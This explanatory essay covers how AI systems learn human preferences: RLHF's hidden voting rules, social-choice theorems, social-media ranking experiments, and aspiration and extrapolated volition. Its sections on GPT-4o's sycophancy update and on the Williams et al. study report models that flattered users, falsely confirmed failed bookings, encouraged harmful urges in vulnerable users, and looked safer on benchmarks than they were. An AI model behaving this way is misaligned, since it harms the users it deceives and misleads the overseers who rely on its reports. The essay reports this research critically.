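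Platforms can also ask people directly, and Kleinberg and colleagues show how a few answers could make a large behavioural record more useful. If users want to see five posts on average but see nine, the four extra posts imply a moreishness of 0.8. If longer visits leave users more satisfied up to a point and less satisfied after it, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. However, the platform should not simply minimise unwanted time, because it would also be zero if users never visited.

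Stated preferences also need interpreting. A woman may say in a survey that she wants to read more and watch less because she thinks she ought to want that. Researchers can build known biases into their models, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a model with an important bias missing will lead to the wrong conclusions. They suggest treating many biases as the result of limited time and attention, which would restrict the kinds of mistake a model can attribute to people.

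A language model may already have learned many of the necessary assumptions, because the web is full of people explaining one another's behaviour. Members of a carers' forum can often tell whether somebody who stays up scrolling is relaxing or exhausted. A developer could use the model's judgement of such cases in place of a formal theory of mistakes. It would then matter whose explanations the model had learned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

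### Many people's choices

Developers usually turn many raters' choices into scores for RLHF with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula from the feed example with *b* set to 1. If one answer's score is 2.2 higher than another's, the model predicts that raters will choose it 90% of the time. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

When 60% of raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting difference in score is about 0.4. The difference is the same whether every rater slightly prefers that answer or 60% strongly prefer it and 40% strongly prefer the alternative, so the model treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's uncertainty.

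*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that scores fitted this way rank the answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose a woman asks what to do about her father, who can no longer live alone. Sixty per cent of raters would rank "Have him move in with you" (A) first, "Pay for help in his own home" (B) second and "Find a care home" (C) last. The other 40% would rank them B, C, A.

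| Answer | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: he moves in | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: help at home | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C: care home | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. But the reward model gives B the highest score, and the developer then trains the assistant to recommend help at home.

This happens because, at the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over all its opponents, must equal the actual one. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual win rates. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in 40% and C in all of them, an average of 70%, so B gets a higher score than A.

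The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any answer, so a real reward model only approximates it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the mathematics is much older than RLHF and that the outcome depends on more than the raters' choices. In the example, B wins only if care-home answers make up more than a fifth of the candidates. If they are rarer, A wins, although no rater has changed their mind. The candidates usually come from the language model itself, so the text it was trained on can affect which answer wins.

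Near-copies cause a similar problem. If the model produces 20 versions of the care-home answer that differ only in wording, the fitting procedure can count them as 20 separate opponents, which helps B. Halpern and colleagues want a reward model's scores to stay almost the same when somebody adds a paraphrase, but standard methods do not guarantee this.

Some developers show each pair of answers to several raters and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Answer A wins both of its contests, so the assistant would now recommend that the father move in.

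The assistant that recommends help at home is not obviously worse, since no rater ranks that answer last, while 40% rank moving in last of the three. Borda count generally favours compromises that most people find acceptable, though critics complain that its results are bland. The problem is that a developer may adopt either rule without noticing, as a side effect of how an engineer cleaned the data.

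### Minorities with more at stake

Both rules can neglect a minority that cares a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the assistant learns not to mention the grants. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including the information would benefit users by an average of 1.2 units, yet 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out.

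Siththaranjan and colleagues call a user's income "hidden context" because it affects the choice but does not appear in the data. They prove that reward models rank answers by average benefit when the unexplained variation is of the same kind for every answer. When it isn't, no method that uses only the comparisons can always recover that order. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because fanatics also have extreme preferences.

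Raters can also exploit Borda count by lying. In the care example, the 60% who want A could claim to prefer the care home to help at home. B's average would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Paid raters may have little reason to lie, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a controversial topic might have one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, each paired with one safe and one harmful reply. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful reply 4% of the time, but its judgements of helpfulness were no better than chance. A model trained on all the choices preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time.

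To remedy this, they had the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply, then judged the reply by the bottom of its range. The best version reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The experiment shows that pooling conflicting choices can do practical damage. But the conflict here was between two sets of instructions, so pooling choices from people with different values may do more or less damage.

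### What Arrow and Sen proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options, whether Borda count or an alternative to it, can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings and produce a consistent order. If everybody prefers one option to another, the result must rank it higher. The order of two options in the result must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. No single person may dictate the result.

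Under the idealised conditions of the Borda theorem, the only one of Arrow's conditions that RLHF violates is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the care example, A beats B when they are the only answers, but B beats A once the care home is included. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe relaxing this condition as the usual lesson of Arrow's theorem. Many workable rules then remain, but they can disagree. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

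In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws the stronger conclusion that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". This is true if universal alignment means satisfying all of Arrow's conditions for every possible set of opinions. But it doesn't show that every way of combining people's judgements is undemocratic, just as Arrow's theorem doesn't show that countries should stop holding elections. Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use, which makes sense because the choice of rule can change the outcome. He also recommends building models for particular groups of users. That would reduce disagreement, but developers building a model only for Dutch carers would still have to combine conflicting opinions, and Arrow's theorem would still apply.

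Mishra also relies on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about individual rights. Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

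If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the libertine will read it and the prude won't, though both would prefer the prude to read it instead of the libertine. Sen proved that no rule can always respect the private choices of at least two people and always follow unanimous preferences. Mishra's example, about whether an assistant should call a political party fascist, does not produce this conflict, because one of the three possible outputs meets all the conditions.

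Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect the private preferences of more than one rater. But Sen's conflict arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A developer can let each user decide whether an assistant brings religion into advice about her parents, and disregard other users' preferences about that advice. The developer will then sometimes override a preference that everybody shares, but many people would accept this to protect private choices. A company can offer such choices as settings even if it uses RLHF to train the default behaviour.

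### How much average benefit RLHF can lose

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which do not show how strongly people feel. Raters' choices contain a little more information, because people choose more consistently when they care a lot about a difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average benefit a training method can lose when it learns only from such choices. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit that any permitted model could give users to the average benefit that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average benefit they could have had.

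They give each user their own benefit from each answer, between 0 and 1, and let *b* again stand for how closely choices follow benefits. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*b*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*b*)/(1 − *e*^−*b*).

This is about 2.5 when *b* is 5. With *b* at 5, a user choosing between benefits of 1 and 0 picks the better answer 99% of the time.

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose that one of many possible answers explains a grant for carers. For 20% of users, this answer has a benefit of 1 and the others have none. For the remaining 80%, it has no benefit and each of the others has a benefit of 0.1. When *b* is 5, the minority nearly always chooses the grant answer, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time because the difference matters little to them. The grant answer therefore wins about half of its comparisons, as does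 every other answer. The pooled choices don't distinguish it from the others, even though its average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

When choices follow benefits very closely, RLHF's distortion is at least about *b*, twice the unavoidable minimum. If the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially with *b*. This can happen when the reward model, which fits the most common comparisons best, puts two rarely compared answers in the wrong order. If the penalty leaves the assistant to choose mainly between those two, it will choose the worse one.

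A method called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the minimum. It skips the scores and looks for a model whose answers would win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model. In the care example, it would choose A, which beats both alternatives. Whether A is better for users than B depends on how strongly the two groups feel, so a method with a better worst case may not give the better result in a particular case.

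These worst-case results do not estimate what users of real assistants lose. The exponential result also requires raters to compare answers that differ greatly from those the starting model would usually give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers match the model's usual ones. The theory is more useful for comparing methods, and it shows that collecting more one-off comparisons does not replace finding out how much an answer matters to people.

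### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfect way of combining preferences would give AI systems the wrong goal. In their view, people form preferences from reasons and values, often at the moment they have to choose, rather than having them as basic facts about themselves. A woman deciding about her father's care thinks about his dignity, her job and a promise she made to her brother, and only then prefers one arrangement. A record of her choice leaves out these reasons, so a system that learned only from the record would have little basis for recommending anything if her father's health changed or her brother released her from the promise.

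A single score also requires that she can compare everything she values on one scale. She may be unable to rank keeping her job against keeping her father at home, yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good to her, a small pay rise would make her choose the job, but many people would still be undecided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could represent such values by ranges or partial rankings, which can leave some pairs unranked. They add that preferences change over time and across settings, so an instruction to satisfy a person's preferences may not specify which ones.

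They also object to how developers interpret raters' choices. A rater told to pick the less harmful answer is judging by that standard and may personally prefer the other answer. Adding up such judgements and calling the result "human preferences" confuses what people want with what they think an assistant should do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For example, if a woman asks about care for her father, a good adviser might have to explain the options honestly, mention costs and public support, and take her father's interests into account too. An assistant that follows these standards can recommend something she did not initially want. Different systems could have different standards, so nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one score. They offer this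 as a research programme and do not claim to have a decisive argument for it.

There is a good case for keeping preferences at the centre of alignment. Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it in rules. Most carers could not write a complete standard for advice about ageing parents, but they can often tell which of two replies would have helped them. RLHF uses this ability, and it has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree.

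Following people's preferences also leaves the decision with those who have to live with it. A daughter may refuse to take in her father because he used to hit her, and she may have told nobody about it. An assistant that gives weight to her choice can respect her reason without knowing it, while one that follows a general standard of filial duty may not.

Arrow's theorem also applies to negotiated standards, because people will rank the proposed standards differently and somebody will have to choose a rule for combining their rankings. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about written constitutions for AI systems, since the principles in a constitution also come from combining preferences.

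Supporters of preferences can also accept most of the mathematical results. The theorems show the limits of learning from bare choices between two options, but developers can collect other kinds of feedback. Conitzer and colleagues list approvals, numerical ratings, rankings, judgements of whole conversations and comments in a person's own words. A developer could also ask people what they would want if they knew more, or which rules they would like an assistant to follow with everybody. The answers would include people's reasons and judgements as well as their wants, which brings the two positions much closer together.

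They still disagree about what should happen when a preference conflicts with an agreed standard. The case for following preferences is strongest when the choice mainly affects the person making it and she knows enough to judge. It is weaker when an assistant advises a daughter about selling her father's house, because he has the most to lose and nobody has recorded his choices.

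## What platform experiments show about clicks and considered wishes

The same record of behaviour can fit several accounts of what a person wants, but researchers can also collect other evidence. They can ask people about the posts a platform picked for them, offer them money to stop using it, or reorder the feed and see what changes. Most such experiments concern social media, but a few concern chatbots, whose users leave a similar record when they click a thumbs-up.

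### The posts that Twitter picked

Social media companies mostly use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, including replying, reposting and staying on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking picks the posts people say they want.

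In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed in random order. For each post they reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Because the newest posts came only from accounts people had chosen to follow, the comparison shows the effect of the ranking beyond that choice.

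The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. (Social scientists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) The ranked posts also left readers angrier and with a worse opinion of the other side.

Participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher than the newest posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower than the newest political posts. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with chronological order. So what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted on politics, though the two roughly agreed on other subjects. The gap is small. The study also did not record what its participants clicked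 on, so the evidence about behaviour comes from Twitter's users in general.

Milli and colleagues next worked out what each person's feed would have looked like if Twitter had ranked by stated preference. They scored a post 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty posts. These feeds contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's own. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and there were fewer posts by political opponents overall.

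Ranking posts by people's stated wishes therefore produced a calmer feed than Twitter's ranking, but one no fairer to their opponents. When the researchers broke ties by putting hostile posts lower, hostility fell a great deal and the extra tilt towards the reader's own side disappeared, but participants had not asked for that rule. The pool was also very small, at twenty posts, and Twitter's ranking had already picked half of them for engagement. Some readers might have welcomed civil posts from the other party if the pool had contained more of them.

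### Students who would pay to be rid of TikTok

A person can also use a platform every day, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a study of more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everybody else stayed on. Then they described a larger study in which all participating students at their university would deactivate their accounts, and asked what that would be worth to them.

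| Average answer of students with an account | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the other participants are leaving anyway | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to leave | $28 | $10 |

By the usual economic measure, 93% of the TikTok users benefited from the app, since they wanted money to give it up. But by a measure that accounts for everyone leaving together, 64% of them would have been better off without it, as would 48% of Instagram users. Students with no TikTok account would have paid $67 on average to get the others off it, which is more than the users would have paid.

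If we set the value of a month without TikTok on campus at zero, then using the app along with everyone else is worth −$28 on average, and being the only one to leave is worth $59 less, or −$87. A student who has only those two options chooses sensibly when she keeps using the app, and she will open it every day. Her record contains only that choice, because nobody offered her a campus without TikTok.

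This problem differs from the temptation in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of users who regret their scrolling. A tempted user could lock the app each morning, but a student who locked it alone would end up with the worst outcome. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was the fear of missing out. A recommender that models each user separately can't detect a wish about what everybody does, and no personal setting can fulfill it. Students would need to decide together, by a vote or some other collective rule.

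The students' answers had consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the large deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. For Instagram, students put the chance of that at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations, so doubt about the plan probably doesn't explain the result. To check whether students just dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, and students wanted to keep those apps. The amounts come from the 2023 working paper, and the version in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal.

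College students may be unusually exposed to this kind of pressure because most of their friends are on the same few apps. A carer who reads a forum at midnight has less to lose by leaving it. The study shows that people can use a product heavily and still wish it didn't exist, but it doesn't show how common this is in the rest of the population.

### Experiments that reorder the feed

Asking people about a feed doesn't show how a different feed would affect them. Until recently only the platforms could test that, but researchers can now write browser extensions that intercept a person's feed, score the posts with a language model, and reorder them before they appear.

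Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title. They looked for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of an average feed. For one week of the ten-day study, the extension moved them far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds. 1,256 people completed the study.

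People who saw fewer of these posts warmed towards the opposing party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people whose feeds the researchers had left alone. People who saw more of them cooled by 2.5 degrees. In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect from the extension.

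The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in likes, reposts, replies or time spent on X. A larger study might have found small differences. But if two feeds produce nearly the same engagement while leaving people with noticeably different feelings about their fellow citizens, a company that looks only at engagement has little reason to prefer either one.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 Americans over six months. One ranking moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. The other three each promoted one kind of post: well-reasoned posts, posts that supporters of both parties would probably value, or posts that contradict political stereotypes.

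Averaged over the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the result of the X experiment. But it is a weaker result, because part of the change came from people cooling towards their own party, whereas the 2.1 degrees on X came entirely from people warming towards their opponents. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

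With the new rankings, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. A company judging by time spent would have counted the new rankings as an improvement on X, while the survey suggests that users liked them a little less. All these effects are tiny, though, and the survey score isn't specific to X.

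Most of the fall in reported experience came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. Adding news also reduced polarisation the most. The researchers don't know why people liked these feeds less, but they suggest that news is often upsetting and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. The ranking that promoted compassion and demoted outrage reduced polarisation almost as much, with no significant fall in experience. What is good for public life can therefore differ both from what people click on and from what they enjoy, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The participants in this experiment had agreed to take part, but a platform that made the same change for all its users would be deciding for people who had not agreed to it.

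### What readers follow and what writers write

These experiments treat some choices as the user's own even though a platform may already have influenced them. Milli and colleagues used the accounts a person follows as a measure of deliberate choice. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this with an experiment published in *Nature*. In 2023, they assigned active X users in the United States to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. The sample was 4,965 users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

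According to a summary by Nature Asia, people assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people back to the chronological feed changed little. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. The algorithm therefore still partly shaped their chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments with Meta, which switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, found no change in political attitudes, since they could measure only the effect of turning the algorithmic feed off.

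Extensions also change what a few thousand people read without changing what the platform rewards. If a whole platform changed its ranking, some writers would adapt, and Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits. That is plausible but untested, and writers might also learn to make hostile posts that the new classifier scores as compassionate. For language models this is the most important gap, because an experiment on readers can't measure how much a ranking system has changed the text that crawlers collect.

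The extensions worked only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Both re-ranking experiments took place in the United States around a bitter election, when there was more hostility in the feeds to remove. The X experiment measured attitudes the day after it ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith quotes a commentary on the experiment by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that results from one platform may not hold on another, or on the same platform four years later.

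### Thumbs-up ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Developers can also train chatbots on users' reactions. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If a woman complained that her brother never visited their father, it might have told her that she was right to cut her brother off. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

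In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The company calls this an early assessment. It does not report training a version of the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered.

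The tests before the release failed in a similar way. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data and released the update. None of its pre-release checks tested for flattery. The same kind of signal therefore helped both to train the model and to approve it, so a fault in that signal could go unnoticed at both stages.

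In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality cannot suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It also admitted, as quoted in a forum post, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user rates an answer within seconds of reading it, so her rating doesn't reflect harm from the advice that she discovers later, such as damage to her relationship with her brother.

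### Training on users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied what could happen if a developer relied heavily on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones.

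In one setting, the user wants to book something and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to rate the chatbot badly for mentioning it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In real life, a carer given this false confirmation for a week of respite care would give a thumbs-up and only learn that there was no booking when no nurse arrived.

In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their urges and gave sensible advice to nearly everyone else. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to spot, but the pattern held when the researchers left those hints out.

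The usual safeguards worked poorly. The researchers added standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, but this barely reduced the harmful advice. It improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores on those tests were indistinguishable from the original's even without the safety data. The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

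The experiment used only simulated users, some of them designed to reward bad advice, so it can't show how many real people rate chatbots this way. It does show that if even a few do, a model can learn to identify them during training, and that an average over all users may hide the resulting behaviour. Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviour when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These models are all from 2024, and neither this experiment nor the GPT-4o episode measures how much today's assistants flatter their users.

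### Whether what people say is a better guide

Stated preferences have well-known faults. People may give the answer that makes them look good, or complain about an app because complaining is easy. If so, the gap between clicks and answers might reflect what is easy or flattering to say more than what people want on reflection.

The Twitter audit offers some evidence against this for political posts. Participants mostly turned down attacks on their own party and kept the rest, whereas people who wanted to look fair-minded would presumably have turned down attacks on either party. This isn't conclusive, because some participants may come from circles where contempt for the other party is respectable. They were also judging particular posts they had just read, which leaves less room for wishful answers than a general question about how they want to spend their evenings.

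The TikTok study guards better against exaggerated answers, because a student who overstated her dislike might have had to pay real money. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked, with no money involved, whether students would prefer a world without the app, and most said yes. In that case, at least, an ordinary survey question led to the same conclusion as the one with money at stake.

The thumbs-up ratings show that asking people is not enough by itself. A thumbs-up is a stated preference too, but the user gives it quickly and before she knows how the advice will turn out. When she is asked, and what she knows by then, may matter as much as whether the evidence is her words or her behaviour.

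None of these experiments tested whether clicks or stated wishes better predict how satisfied people will be later, or what they will regret. Stray and colleagues came closest, by recording time on each platform and asking people about their experiences over the previous two weeks. But they compared feeds, and did not check which measure better predicted what each person would think months later. For now, the claim that stated wishes are the better guide rests mainly on argument. A platform could test it by randomly giving some users a feed ranked by their clicks and others a feed ranked by what they say they want, then asking both groups after several months whether they were glad they had spent the time there.

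## Whether a system can learn who a person hopes to become

Suppose a platform asks its users after six months whether they are glad of the time they spent there. Using the platform may have changed what they value. A woman who watched videos every night may approve because the feed altered her tastes, but if she had spent those evenings learning to draw, she might approve of that instead. Both answers would be sincere, though they would reflect different values. A system that learns only what she wants today will miss what she hopes to want later, but if it waits for her later judgment, it may influence that judgment in the meantime.

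### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open a video feed, while a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt called it a "second-order volition" when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. An actor may want to feel a murderer's hatred for a role without wanting to act on it, so he has the second-order desire but not the volition. A carer who wants to act on her wish for sleep rather than her wish for one more video has both.

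In one of Frankfurt's examples, given in notes from Pomona College, an addict takes a drug although he would rather not act on his desire for it. Frankfurt says this man's will is not free, because it is not the will he wants to have. A "wanton", by contrast, has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If both men take the drug every day, a record of their behaviour will show no difference between them.

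People can usually report their second-order desires, so a system could learn many of them by asking. It could infer some from behavior, since a woman who locks her video app each morning probably wishes she wanted to watch less. But a second-order desire isn't always a better guide than a first-order one. A daughter who resents nursing her father may wish she didn't, but only because her family has always expected her to nurse him.

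### Values a person does not yet understand

Asking works less well when people want something they don't yet understand. Suppose the carer's father loves classical music, which has always bored her, and she would like to learn to hear what he hears in it. She can report this wish, but she can't say what she would come to love in the music, because she would know that only once she loved it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some "transformative experiences", such as having a child, change both what a person understands and what she cares about. The person can't work out in advance what such an experience will be worth to her, because she has to go through it to understand it. On this view, she has no settled preference for a system to discover. Even a correct prediction that she would be happy as a mother would reflect the judgement of her future self.

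In *Aspiration*, Callard (2019) starts from the similar puzzle of how it can be rational to pursue something when only the person one will become can access the reason for it. She answers in part that people seldom change all at once. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* describes how people considering having children will, on and off, imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children. By the time they decide, they have already begun to learn what parents care about. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the assumption that a person simply decides to change and the change then follows.

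Callard calls the reasons that guide this work "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person has not yet acquired. Such a reason appeals partly to who she is now and partly to who she hopes to be. The carer might put on a symphony because it will please her father, and also because she suspects there is something in it she can't hear yet. Aeon's introduction to a video with Callard also uses the example of learning to appreciate classical music.

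DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes Callard's remark that "Aspirants are characteristically needy people", who depend on parents, teachers and coaches for help because they can see that their own idea of the value they hope to acquire is inadequate. An AI assistant could give some of this help, but it would then be guiding a person who is poorly placed to judge the guidance.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who take up music presumably enjoy some of it from the start. If the reviewer is right, a new value may first appear in a person's behaviour as small pleasures, but if Callard is right, it will look more like effort without much enjoyment, which is harder to tell apart from a chore.

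### What records and published writing contain

A record of a person's past choices holds little evidence of her aspirations, because she has mostly not acted on them yet. Her first attempts are also easy to misread. If she starts listening to a string quartet but goes back to her videos after four minutes, a recommender that predicts clicks will probably offer her fewer quartets. If she tries twice more over the next few months, her repeated attempts suggest that she wants something from this music, but a system trained to predict what she will finish will mostly learn that she doesn't finish quartets.

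People write about who they hope to become. In advice forums, they admit that they shouted at their mothers and ask how to stop, and others explain what helped them. Diaries record the wish to change while it is still uncertain, and a memoir may follow it over twenty years. A model trained on enough of this writing could learn which kinds of help tend to work and what beginners usually misunderstand.

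However, the system would learn from an unusual group of people. Most diaries are never published. People who gave up on a goal rarely publish a memoir about it. Those who succeeded describe their beginnings with hindsight, which can make a hesitant start look like the first step of a plan. Quality filters that score first-person writing lower may also remove some of the published accounts.

Other people's stories also can't show whether this particular woman will come to love music. But a music teacher doesn't know who her pupils will become either. She knows the music, and she judges from their questions what they are ready to hear next. Many people who love quartets have written about them on the web, so a model could learn from them what is valuable in the music, and use the woman's own questions to learn about her. This is a more modest task than predicting her future self, and it lets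 her find out for herself whether the music was worth the effort.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a much more ambitious proposal for the goal people should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. The machine would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we ..." and had matured further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agree. Gabriel's "ideal preferences" are a related target for ordinary assistants.

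Yudkowsky's argument begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but would hardly help him, and most people would agree that in some sense he wants box B. In a second example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want to kill Steve in the sense that matters, because the killing conflicts with the person Fred hopes to become.

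Yudkowsky measures how far such reasoning has gone by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. Telling the carer about a home-care grant she had never heard of is a short step. Deciding on her behalf that she would be happier if she gave up her job and moved in with her father is at least a medium one.

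When combining people's extrapolated wishes, the machine would consider how strongly and clearly they hold them, so a firm wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. It would also treat distant predictions as stronger reasons to prevent things than to promote them. Yudkowsky imagines that our unrecognisably advanced descendants value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to make people eat more of it today, but perhaps a good reason to stop anyone destroying the existing cheesecakes. He treats these rules as provisional.

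One advantage of the proposal over writing today's values into a machine is that it tracks how people would revise their views, so it could let a society outgrow its mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a machine to pursue glorious deaths in battle. People who disagree about morality might also agree on the method before they know what it will recommend.

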